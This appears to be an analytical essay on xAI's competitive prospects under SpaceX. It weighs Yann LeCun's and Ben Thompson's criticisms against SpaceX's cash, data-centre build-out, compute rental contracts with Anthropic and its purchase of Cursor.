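Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told CNBC in June that xAI was "kind of a failure, frankly," because its founding team had left. TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Musk's treatment of that team would make it very difficult to hire top people, and that Musk rented out his computers because it was "the only way he can recoup the cost".

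LeCun's first reason is the weakest, because a company can lose its founders and still make a good product. Grok 4.5 came out a month after he spoke. His point about hiring has held up better, though not completely, since Devendra Chaplot had joined in March. But SpaceX got most of its new engineers by buying their employer for $60 billion, which few companies would do if they could recruit such people one at a time. Musk later told his own staff much the same thing as LeCun about the rent.

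LeCun's judgment of xAI partly reflects his view of the whole industry. He doubts that any company can get very far with large language models, and he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are in trouble too. He also has a competing interest, since he founded AMI Labs, which is developing a different kind of AI.

The analyst Ben Thompson made a narrower case in May, writing that xAI was "not well-suited" to the contest over models, "temperamentally and economically". Advisor Perspectives quotes him to support its argument that Musk's real advantage is building physical systems quickly. The speed at which Colossus was built and the rent both support this. But xAI had left half of that computer idle, so Musk's companies were much better at building data centres than at using them.

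The case that xAI can still compete rests mainly on money and chips. SpaceX had $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), twice as much as nine months earlier. By the summer, its computing capacity had more than tripled in a year to 1.4 gigawatts, and in November it announced $74 billion of new data centres in Arizona and Texas. If SpaceX keeps building at that rate, it can rent computing capacity to Anthropic and still give Grok more chips than most developers have. SpaceX also now owns a popular coding tool and its records.

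xAI already had most of these advantages in March. It was never short of computers. It lacked experienced researchers and had not focused on coding early enough, and both problems are harder to fix with money than a shortage of computers. Cursor may help with both, but four months after the purchase closed, it is too early to tell, because training a new large model on Cursor's data and releasing it could take longer than that. Grok 5 will be a better test than any model xAI released in 2026.

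By the autumn, SpaceX had clearly succeeded at renting out its servers. Nicolas Owens, an analyst at Morningstar, said it made far more from renting than from Grok, and that renting was probably the better use of its servers in the short term because Grok was not a leading model. *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026) calls this position paradoxical because SpaceX earns most when its competitors do well.

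It also leaves SpaceX exposed to them. Anthropic's contracts are worth up to $120.5 billion and run until 2029, and Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, in December 2026. But the no-cancellation periods end in January and March 2027, after which either side can leave with 90 days' notice. If LeCun is right that AI companies are relying on their investors' money, a crash would reduce SpaceX's rental income before it hurt Grok. Craig Moffett of the research firm MoffettNathanson similarly argues that the boom can last only if businesses outside the technology sector start paying for AI. SpaceX does not disclose how much of its AI revenue comes from such businesses.

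Musk, too, could cancel. If Grok 5 is as good as he predicts, he will want those chips back, and he could give notice on the first of them around when he expects Grok to pass Opus 5.5.
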